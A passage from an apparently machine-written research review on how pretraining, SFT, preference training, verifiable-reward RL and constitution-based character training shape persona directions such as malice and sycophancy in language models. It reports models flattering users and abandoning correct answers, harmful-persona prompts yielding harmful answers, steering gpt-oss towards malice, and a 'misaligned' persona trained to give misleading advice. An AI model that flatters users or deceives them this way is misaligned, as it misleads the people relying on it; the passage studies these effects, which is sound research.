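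Sycophancy doesn't follow this pattern. Of its 15 base-model directions, 13 had a larger effect after DPO than after SFT, and the average gain rose from 6.2 to 7.2, then fell to 6.4 after RLVR. The evidence for suppression therefore comes mostly from the models' own directions, where the gain fell from 41.5 to 26.1. That fall is large, but the measurement is noisy. The sycophancy gain also fell from 36.2 to 16.2 between the last two base checkpoints, which are less than 1% of pretraining apart. For malice, the 15-point fall at DPO is easier to distinguish from noise, because no two neighbouring base checkpoints differed by more than 11.7 points.

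The rise at SFT is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to easier extraction, because a model trained to follow instructions writes better examples of a trait and so gives a cleaner direction. This may explain much of the rise for sycophancy, where the direction from the base model shows no such increase. It can't fully explain the rise for malice, because the direction extracted from the base model, before SFT, had a larger effect on the SFT model (24.0) than on the base model (16.5). A slightly stronger push (0.55 instead of 0.5) and the switch to chat prompts may have contributed.

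If the rise at SFT is partly an artefact, part of the fall at DPO is too. Measured with each model's own direction, the malice gain was 16.5 at the end of pretraining and 17.2 after DPO. DPO made the model harder to steer than it was after SFT, but on this measure impoliteness was the only trait for which the finished model was harder to steer than the base model. The other three traits ended post-training with slightly higher gains than in the base model.

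Impoliteness almost disappeared at SFT, when the model's own direction raised the score by only 2.5 points. The researchers attribute this to the polite example answers used in SFT. Yet the base model's impoliteness direction raised the same SFT model's score by 20 points. They applied that direction at a later layer and more strongly, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the SFT model could clearly still be made rude. A model just trained on polite examples may write only mildly rude answers when told to be rude, and those answers may give a poor direction.

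RLVR had a small effect with both sets of directions. Gains fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points on the final base directions. On the models' own directions, gains rose by two or three points for malice and impoliteness, but fell by 2.5 for humour and 5.9 for sycophancy. None of these changes looks reliable, given how much the gains vary between base checkpoints.

These numbers all measure steering gains, not default behaviour, and for sycophancy the two may have moved in opposite directions. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 gave up correct answers more often after DPO than after SFT. The steering gain from the model's own sycophancy direction, however, fell between those stages. The results may differ because the two studies test different sides of sycophancy, but DPO may also have made the model more sycophantic by default, leaving less room for steering to increase it. The unsteered scores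 would help settle this, but the steering study's tables list only the gains. "Suppression" is a reasonable word for the change in malice, since we wouldn't expect a finished chat model to be malicious by default, but it could be badly misleading for sycophancy.

It is also unclear which property of DPO caused the fall in the malice gain. The researchers suggest preference signals against harmful content. But in about half of the Olmo 3 pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model, so the fall could come from learning to imitate that difference. The researchers didn't test this by retraining the model on different pairs.

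The stages also always came in the same order. RLVR started from a model already trained with DPO, so its small effect might mean that rewarding correct answers has little effect on character by itself, or that DPO had already made the changes RLVR would otherwise have made. Only runs that change one part of the training at a time can distinguish these explanations. The four traits also leave out proneness to hallucination, perhaps the trait that rewards for correct answers would be most likely to affect.

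### A second model family

A replication used Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model with different training data. Its earliest available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. The extraction recipe already worked there for malice and impoliteness, with gains of 10.9 and 22.9 points. Sycophancy gained 8.5 points, which narrowly missed significance. The directions rotated less than in Olmo 3, as expected when the first measurement comes later. Sadism again became more common in malicious text during pretraining, but indirect sycophancy did not decline this time.

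In the finished Apertus chat model, directions from the end of pretraining raised sycophancy by 29.8 points and impoliteness by 28.7, far more than in Olmo 3. Malice rose by only 4.5, even though the same direction, applied less strongly, had raised it by 14.0 in the base model. Most earlier malice directions had even less effect. The finished model therefore resists steering towards malice but not towards the other two traits. It had preference training, which fits the idea that such training particularly affects malice. However, the study tested only the finished version, so it can't show at which stage the resistance appeared.

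The Apertus results are another reason for caution about the sycophancy numbers. The study's tables list gains of both 11.6 and 26.3 points at the same layer and strength, on what appears to be the same final base model. This unexplained difference is comparable in size to the fall attributed to DPO in Olmo 3.

### The position of the default character

Lu and colleagues measured position instead of steering gain. They compared ordinary answers from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with each model's answers in 275 roles.

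They ran principal component analysis on the role averages and found that between 4 and 19 components were enough to account for 70% of the variation. They then rescaled each component so that the roles at its two ends had the values 0 and 1. The default assistant was near the end of the first component, only 0.03 away. On each of the next nine, it was closer to the middle than to either end, at a distance of 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer one.

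The first component was also much the same in all three models, and role scores on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair. Part of this similarity may come from the data, because the averages included both full and partial role-play, and any collection that mixes the two will tend to vary between "assistant" and "not assistant". But the analysis gave a similar result with 240 traits in place of roles, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

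For later experiments, the researchers used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average default activation minus the average activation over fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The near-identical components in Gemma's base version suggest that this axis came from pretraining. To test this more directly, the researchers reversed the Olmo 3 experiment by steering base models with the axis from their chat versions. Since base models don't hold conversations, the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. When steered towards the assistant end, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B more often described therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and less often described a religious purpose. They also described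 themselves as friendly or kind more often.

This is better evidence than the similarity of the components, because it shows that the axis affects what the base model writes. In the base models the axis mostly promotes helpful human characters, whereas in the chat models it also separates an AI from a human. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character draws on human helpers in the pretraining text and gains further associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

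They also conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to that character. In one test, they assigned models a harmful persona before asking a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they were asked the question alone. In another test, models talked with a simulated user for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI.

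The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so a comparison of two training methods has to use the same prompts for both. Otherwise, a model tested on emotional conversations could appear to have moved away from its default character when only the subject had changed.

An intervention shows that position on the axis affects behaviour as well as going along with it. The researchers set a minimum position τ and corrected any activation that fell below it:

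$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position on it. If the minimum is 5, the formula moves an activation at 3 up the axis by 2 units and leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. Applying the formula to several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

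These results cover only base models and finished ones. The study didn't track the assistant's position through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which stage put the default character at the edge.

### What finished models show, hide and resist

The work on Olmo 3 covers four traits. Zeng and colleagues measured 53 traits in two finished models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and sorted them by the score without steering and the average gain at the highest steering strength. A trait is "natural" if the model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is "steerable" if the model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10. It is "intractable" if the model scores below 70 and steering adds little, or if the recipe yields no usable direction.

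By this count, Qwen3-8B had 24 natural, 28 steerable and 1 intractable traits. In gpt-oss-20b, 29 were natural, 18 steerable and 5 intractable, with malice left out because the model would not write the examples. The models differed mainly in the 19 general traits of character and style, of which 16 were steerable in Qwen and 7 in gpt-oss. The researchers suggest that post-training committed gpt-oss more firmly for or against particular dispositions, but they acknowledge that the two models also differ in size, design and pretraining.

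The traits with the largest gains were mostly ones that developers try to remove. Steering raised exaggeration by 42.3 points in Qwen and 45.5 in gpt-oss. Hallucination, which the Olmo 3 study left out, rose by 38.6 in Qwen, and sycophancy rose by 32.7 in gpt-oss. Seventeen of the traits concern how a therapist behaves, and a psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of them desirable. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the other ten were.

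Zeng and colleagues infer that a model's defaults follow the norms it was trained towards. This is plausible, but they tested no base models or intermediate checkpoints, so a trait they call natural could have been just as strong before post-training. The scores without steering also depend on the questions. One humour question was "Tell me a joke", which almost guarantees a high score. In gpt-oss, adding the humour direction lowered the humour score by 27.4 points, so that direction was plainly not a good one, whatever the model's default. gpt-oss also judged both models' answers, including its own.

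The most informative result is for malice. The researchers couldn't extract a malice direction from gpt-oss because it refused to write malicious responses. AMORAL-GPT-OSS, an already published version of the model fine-tuned further to complete requests regardless of honesty or consent, did write them. Its malicious responses had an average malice score of 55.6 and its harmless ones 3.8, so the researchers could extract a direction from it. When they added that direction to the original gpt-oss, the malice score reached 61.6 at the best layer.

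The standard deviation of that score was 44.4 on a 100-point scale, so many answers were very malicious and many weren't malicious at all. Some of the harmless answers were refusals that began in the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model would start reasoning towards a harmful reply, write that the content broke its policy, and then refuse.

So post-training can stop a model from writing malicious text on request while leaving it sensitive to a malice direction. The experiment doesn't show that the original model already used this direction, because the extra fine-tuning might have shaped it. The result still matters when comparing training stages, because training can seem to have erased a trait when the model has only begun to refuse the extraction prompts. Testing the model with a direction extracted from an earlier checkpoint or a closely related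 model can help check for this.

### The persona selection model

These findings fit the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a story requires some representation of the person speaking. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant's traits explain most of the behaviour users see. Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't claim to have invented the idea, and they are unsure how complete an explanation it is.

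On this account, training on a response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips security holes into another person's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so the account predicts emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. It also explains why the effect goes away when the training prompts ask for insecure code, since writing it on request is weak evidence about anyone's character.

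Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of recurring features. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the chat model built from it. Features for sycophancy and sarcasm that respond to people in pretraining text also change the Assistant's behaviour when researchers add them to its activations.

The Olmo 3 results support the first half of the account. Directions for three traits exist early in pretraining, and later versions of these directions steer the chat model. The Assistant Axis adds the same kind of evidence by working from the chat model back to the base model. Both results would have been different if post-training had built the Assistant's character from scratch.

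The account's second half, that post-training selects and refines a character, is harder to test because "refines" could cover almost any change. Steering the finished Olmo 3 model with its own sycophancy direction had nearly three times the effect of steering it with the base model's. This could be refinement, or post-training could have built something new on top of what was there. An experiment would count against the account only if it found a trait direction that works in the chat model but does nothing in the base model. Lu and colleagues have run that kind of test for the Assistant Axis, but the Olmo 3 study did not try the chat models' directions in the base model.

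The existing results also fit a simpler explanation, that post-training changes a network only slightly. Most of what pretraining built would then survive, and the directions would transfer just as well, whether or not the network represents anything like a character. Unlike this explanation, the persona selection model predicts which traits move together and which training data will move them.

One finding about preference data is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Blank and colleagues showed that training Olmo 3 on pairs in which nobody visibly gives in to a user made it more sycophantic. For the rule to hold, something in those neutral answers must suggest a sycophantic writer. A warm or eager style might do so, but the answers might equally carry traces of the model that wrote them, which a human reader wouldn't recognize as signs of character. A first test would be to measure the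 chosen and rejected answers along the sycophancy direction before training. If the chosen answers lay further along it, that would support the rule.

The account doesn't imply which stage should change traits most. Applied to RLVR, its rule suggests that rewarding correct sums should change the Assistant's traits very little, because a kind character and a cruel one are about equally likely to produce them. The rule also suggests that rewarding cheating could change those traits a lot. The small changes at the last stage of Olmo 3 are consistent with the first prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because the order of the stages was fixed.

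The RLVR stage of Olmo 3 Instruct was small compared with its pretraining run, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to trait directions if reinforcement learning were the larger of the two. A LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* covers whether models will remain persona-like as reinforcement learning grows, or whether goals might emerge that belong to no character. One commenter considers this question especially important and cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers come to use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

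## What do preference and constitution-based training do to character traits?

Each comparison in preference training records which of two whole responses was preferred. Suppose a user shares a business plan that has a serious flaw. One answer opens with praise and reaches the flaw in its last paragraph, while the other opens with the flaw. If the person comparing them picks the first, the data record that choice but not whether the praise, the order, the length or the confident tone decided it. DPO then makes the whole chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A reward model learns from many such choices which features people like, including manner. By contrast, when a program checks a sum, the manner of the response doesn't affect the result.

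In constitution-based training, whole responses are also scored, but developers write down which qualities should count. If sycophancy comes from people's preference for agreement, these written criteria should reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on how strong that preference is and how training turns it into behaviour.

### How much do people prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. Nearly every assistant at the time had learned from human feedback, including these five, so the results couldn't show that the feedback caused the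 sycophancy.

The researchers therefore examined 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

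Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the feature's regression weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

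One problem with this analysis is that agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A language model first labels whether each of the user's claims is valid, then grades the response on a seven-step scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its grades matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so less practised judges might agree with the model less often.

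They applied the grader to three preference datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
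|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people's choices teach models to flatter. That seems right for Community Alignment but too generous for Chatbot Arena. Of the kinds of claim they list, the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena was largest for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm. It also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

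The difference may be related to who judges the answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it, whereas an independent judge may not hold the belief. Chatbot Arena voters usually judge answers to their own questions, so its result for invalid claims fits the conjecture. But HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

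Even justified agreement could cause problems. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement regardless of whether the user is right.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A 6-point advantage in comparisons may be enough to change a model's character, because a reward model turns preferences into scores and training can amplify small differences in score. A response that people choose 56% of the time gets a score about 0.24 higher than its rival, since σ(0.24) = 0.56.

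The best solution to the training objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose the model agrees with it a fraction p of the time. If every agreeing response scores g more than every correcting one, the new rate of agreement is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{p\,e^{g/\beta}+1-p}$$

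With g at 0.24 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 11. This would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 73%, or from 1% to 10%. Real training stops short of the best solution, so these figures overstate the effect, but they show how a slight preference among people can become a strong tendency in a model.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version in which scores can vary within each group:

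$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here m₁, m₀ and Z are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses, correcting responses and all responses, respectively. When the model almost never agrees with the falsehood, p(1 − p) is close to zero, which somewhat limits how much training can increase agreement.

The exponential can make rare, very high scores matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are beautifully written, score 1, so that agreeing answers average 0.05. With β at 1, m₁ is 1.09 and m₀ is 1.65, so training reduces agreement. With β at 0.1, m₁ is about 1,100 and m₀ is 148, so training increases agreement. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong and increase it when the penalty is weak.

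Counting which response won, as the comparison of the three datasets does, is also not enough to predict which way training will push, because scores depend on how lopsided people's choices are in each pair. If the reward model can fit the choices exactly, the average score difference between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing one. Suppose 60% of people choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% choose the correction in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreeing answers get 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so correcting answers score higher on average.

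Measuring the reward models directly is more informative. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Even though these questions have known answers, the agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

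They then sampled N responses from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This method selects among answers without training the model, but the researchers also tested a version trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. It was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model across the full set of prompts.

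The 30% to 40% figure doesn't fully explain that last result, because the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The reward gaps may have been larger where it favoured agreement, rare high scores may have dominated, or PPO may have spread agreement from some prompts to others. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, and its effect depends on the reward, the penalty and the model's existing behaviour.

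### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which combined candidate improvements in the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI says the result of reinforcement learning depends partly on the relative weights of the reward signals.

A combination of signals could turn out differently because the result depends on their weights. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4, but if they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one leads by 0.2. OpenAI doesn't give the real weights in its account, but it describes this kind of change when it says the new signals weakened the influence of the main one.

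Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks also come from the people who wrote the prompts, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophancy. The trial with a small group of users before launch relied on these clicks too, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, training on their clicks will make the model more flattering, and the model will then score better in a trial that counts clicks. The good trial result should therefore have reassured OpenAI less than it did.

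Memory may have contributed to the sycophancy without any change in the weights. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested a similar effect in 14 models. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a profile matching the user was placed directly before the question. It also rose after earlier conversation that revealed a persona, even someone else's, but fell slightly after long analytical text with no persona. A developer who measures a model's position on the sycophancy direction using bare prompts could miss this effect, because the same weights would behave differently with a user's profile in the context.

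OpenAI first tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt on the Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. It has since committed to treating personality problems, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. Its first statement said that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Written principles don't automatically prevent such side effects.

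### Does preference training remove a trait?

When preference training reduces a trait, the model may have lost the ability to express it or may only have stopped using that ability. The training objective doesn't require the model to lose the ability. Its optimal solution multiplies the probability of a bad response by a small positive number, and the objective gives no further reward for removing the mechanism that produced the response.

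In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They found vectors in its layers that make toxic words more likely when activated, then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The model produced much less toxic text afterwards, but the vectors had hardly changed. DPO had shifted the residual stream so that it activated them less. When the researchers made a few of the corresponding units more sensitive, the model produced toxic text again.

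This is strong evidence that preference training can bypass a behaviour without removing it. But it comes from one small model, and producing toxic words is simpler than having a malicious character.

Newer evidence on malice supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that the malice direction from Olmo 3's base model still worked after DPO, at about half its earlier strength. Zeng and colleagues could still steer gpt-oss towards malice, but they tested only the finished model, so their results don't show which part of post-training taught it to refuse. These results don't rule out that longer training could remove a trait from a larger model. For now, it is safer to assume that further fine-tuning could bring back a trait that no longer appears in a model's answers.

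### From principles to descriptions of a character

If people's preferences are the source of the problem, one response is to get feedback from somewhere else. Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports feedback derived from explicit rules or from other models. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method from 2022, uses this kind of feedback.

The principles in that method mainly concerned the content of answers. Anthropic added what it calls character training with Claude 3 in 2024, to give the model traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell, who worked on it, described a variant of Constitutional AI. Researchers write descriptions of the traits, and the model then writes questions that might bring out each trait, answers them in several ways and ranks the responses by how well they fit the description. The data contains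 no human comparisons, although Anthropic says researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI was using it when it trained the GPT-4o update. But a written standard changes a model only as far as the rewards reflect it, and in that update other rewards seem to have outweighed it.

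A standard can also encourage the trait it is supposed to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values catalogued from real conversations with AI and picked 20 that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one scoring rubric that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores.

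After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than their counterparts. On the 0-to-6 scale of agreeability, the difference was 0.17. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. These differences are small for values selected to cause trouble, and part of them may come from the suppressing rubrics making their models franker. The evidence is also limited to one small model. A value such as "Be supportive" leaves the judge to decide whether support includes telling someone they are wrong. No person compared answers during this training, so removing human raters isn't enough to remove the pressure towards agreement.

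The largest developers keep the details of their character training private. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, outsiders don't know its core trade-offs or exactly how to study it, so the public recipe is worth following closely.

### Open Character Training, step by step

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) starts with three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their developers had already post-trained all three, so the method changes an existing assistant rather than creating one from a base model.

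The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements for each of 11 personas. Some personas are styles, such as sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant. Others relate directly to the traits discussed here. One is sycophantic, one ("misaligned") hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, and one ("flourishing") tells hard truths and puts humanity's interests first. The constitutions are written in the first person, as if the character were describing itself, whereas Anthropic's published constitution from 2023 told a judge to choose the response with more of some quality. One statement for the humorous persona is that it isn't afraid to tease people gently. The researchers revised the wording after seeing how early versions turned out.

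In the next step, called distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers questions in character. The small model, or student, answers the same questions without the constitution. DPO then trains the student on these pairs, with the teacher's answer as chosen, the student's as rejected, and β set to 0.1. Some questions come from a general dataset, and others are designed to bring out particular statements in the constitution. The training loss also includes a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. The DPO loss alone depends only on the contrast between the two answers, so it can improve even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

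The constitution affects training at this stage only through what the teacher writes, since no judge applies it. The student therefore learns every consistent difference between itself and the in-character teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, including differences unrelated to the character. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 picked up sycophancy from pairs built in much the same way. A useful control would be to train on answers the same teacher writes without the constitution, to separate the teacher's effect from the character's.

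In the last step, introspection, the student writes its own training data. It generates 1,000 responses to each of ten reflection prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself. The nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing both sides in the same persona. It then goes through one round of supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 transcripts. The aim is for the model to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave out.

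Both steps train small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and leave the original weights unchanged. The researchers merged the adapters from the two steps and published the merged adapters for every persona and model, along with the training data.

### What changed in the trained models

Asking a model to describe its own personality is unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues inferred its preferences from its choices. They gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and a judge model guessed which trait it had picked. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, the type of rating used for chess players. A trait that scores 200 points above another should be picked over it about three times in four.

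Models trained on the flourishing and loving constitutions both chose traits such as arrogance less often. The flourishing model also favoured ethics more and sycophancy less, while the loving model became gentler and more contemplative. The misaligned model chose to be argumentative more often and remorseful less often.

Maiya and colleagues take the decline of opposing traits as a sign that the model learned the constitution's intent as well as its wording, because the constitutions describe only the desired traits. This argument is weaker than it looks because Elo scores are relative, so when some traits win more often, others have to lose more often. However, the traits that lost were the natural opposites of the desired ones rather than a random selection, which does support the interpretation.

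The three models also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models ranked all the traits in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Each model's scores also spread out, so its preferences for and against traits became stronger.

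A constitution may be able to impose the same character on any model, but all three students learned from the same teacher model, which also served as the judge. Students that copy one teacher will resemble one another whether or not the teacher follows a constitution. Training each student with a different teacher would separate the constitution's effect from the teacher's.

Another set of experiments tested how firmly models keep an assigned persona. Each model answered 500 questions with one of eight added instructions to drop the persona, such as a request to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to its real identity. A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Models that got their persona from a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering with a trait direction held up much better in Llama and Gemma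 but did poorly in Qwen. Character training did best on average.

The comparison with prompting is a little uneven, since a model that follows a system prompt is playing a role and is right to stop when asked. But this also makes it interesting that, after character training, telling the model to "be yourself" no longer brought back the old assistant persona.

In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The table gives the classifier's F1 score (maximum 1), which combines how many cases of each persona the classifier finds with how often its guesses are right.

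| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection clearly added something, but it is less clear whether self-description was responsible. The models with introspection also had more training, and the experiment did not include a model that received the extra training on more of the teacher's answers instead.

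Steering did worst on quality. A judge model comparing pairs of answers for coherence preferred the character-trained model to the steered one in 78% of cases for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. Steered answers sometimes degenerated into long strings of capitals and hyphens. Character training beat prompting about 90% of the time in Llama and Qwen but only 56.5% of the time in Gemma, which is close to chance given a standard error of 6 points.

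Maiya and colleagues also conclude that character training leaves general ability intact, with notable losses only for the misaligned persona. Most of their scores fit this conclusion, but Qwen's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, do not. Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are only about 1 point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect isn't general, since Llama fell by 3 points or less with the same personas and Gemma rose slightly. Still, Qwen's results show that training on a constitution that includes telling hard truths doesn't guarantee more accurate answers.

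The misaligned persona did worse on almost everything. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%. Its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, so the model may still be able to answer correctly but give wrong answers instead. As with toxicity in GPT-2, the scores don't show whether the model lost the ability or just isn't using it.

The trait scores, resistance to instructions, coherence ratings and benchmark results all measure behaviour, meaning what the models write or which answers they favour. The experiments used activations only for steering, as a comparison. A character that persists when the model is told to drop it is probably part of the model's default state, but training could have produced it by changing the model's position on its existing trait directions or by rotating the directions themselves.

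The published adapters make it possible to test this, because each character-trained model can be compared with its untouched original. The sycophantic persona provides a check on the method. If training on a constitution of flattery does not move the model further along the original sycophancy direction, then that direction can no longer measure sycophancy in the trained model, and a low reading for the flourishing persona would be little evidence of low sycophancy. The release merges distillation with introspection, so the comparison would show only their combined effect. Separating them would require rerunning the recipe and saving the model after DPO.

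## What does verifiable-reward RL do to character traits?

When a program checks only the final number, a correct solution earns the same reward whether it is warm or curt. The model's manner can still change, because some ways of writing lead to correct answers more often. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens and measures how RLVR affects a model's ability to play a character.

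### How a check on the answer filters style

With a 0/1 reward, the factor exp(r/β) in the best solution to the training objective is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every correct response and 1 for every wrong one. If responses in style s are correct with probability μ(s), adding up the correct and wrong ones gives that style's new share:

$$\pi^*(s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\big]$$

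If a model writes half of its solutions in a plain style and half in a chatty one, and 60% of the plain ones and 40% of the chatty ones are correct, then at β = 1 the plain share rises from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.1 it reaches 60%. Lowering β further can't raise it above 60%, because in the limit the model gives only correct answers, and 60% of its original correct answers were plain.

If a judge instead gives a reward of 1 for the plain style, whether or not the answer is correct, the plain share becomes 73% at β = 1 and almost 100% at β = 0.1. Rewarding a style can almost eliminate the alternative, whereas rewarding correct answers favours a style only to the extent that it is correct more often. That can still greatly reduce the share of a style that rarely works. If the chatty solutions were correct only 1% of the time, the plain share could reach 98%.

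These numbers are ideal output probabilities and don't describe what has changed inside the model.

The 60% ceiling also assumes that training can raise the share of correct answers within each style, but changing style is often easier than getting better at mathematics. If accuracy stayed fixed at 60% and 40%, only the mix of styles could change, and the best solution at β = 0.1 would be 88% plain. Runs without a divergence penalty, such as Olmo 3's, have no ceiling. Once every answer in such a run is correct, any mix of styles earns the same reward, so the final mix depends on the path training takes.

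### Playing a character after RLVR

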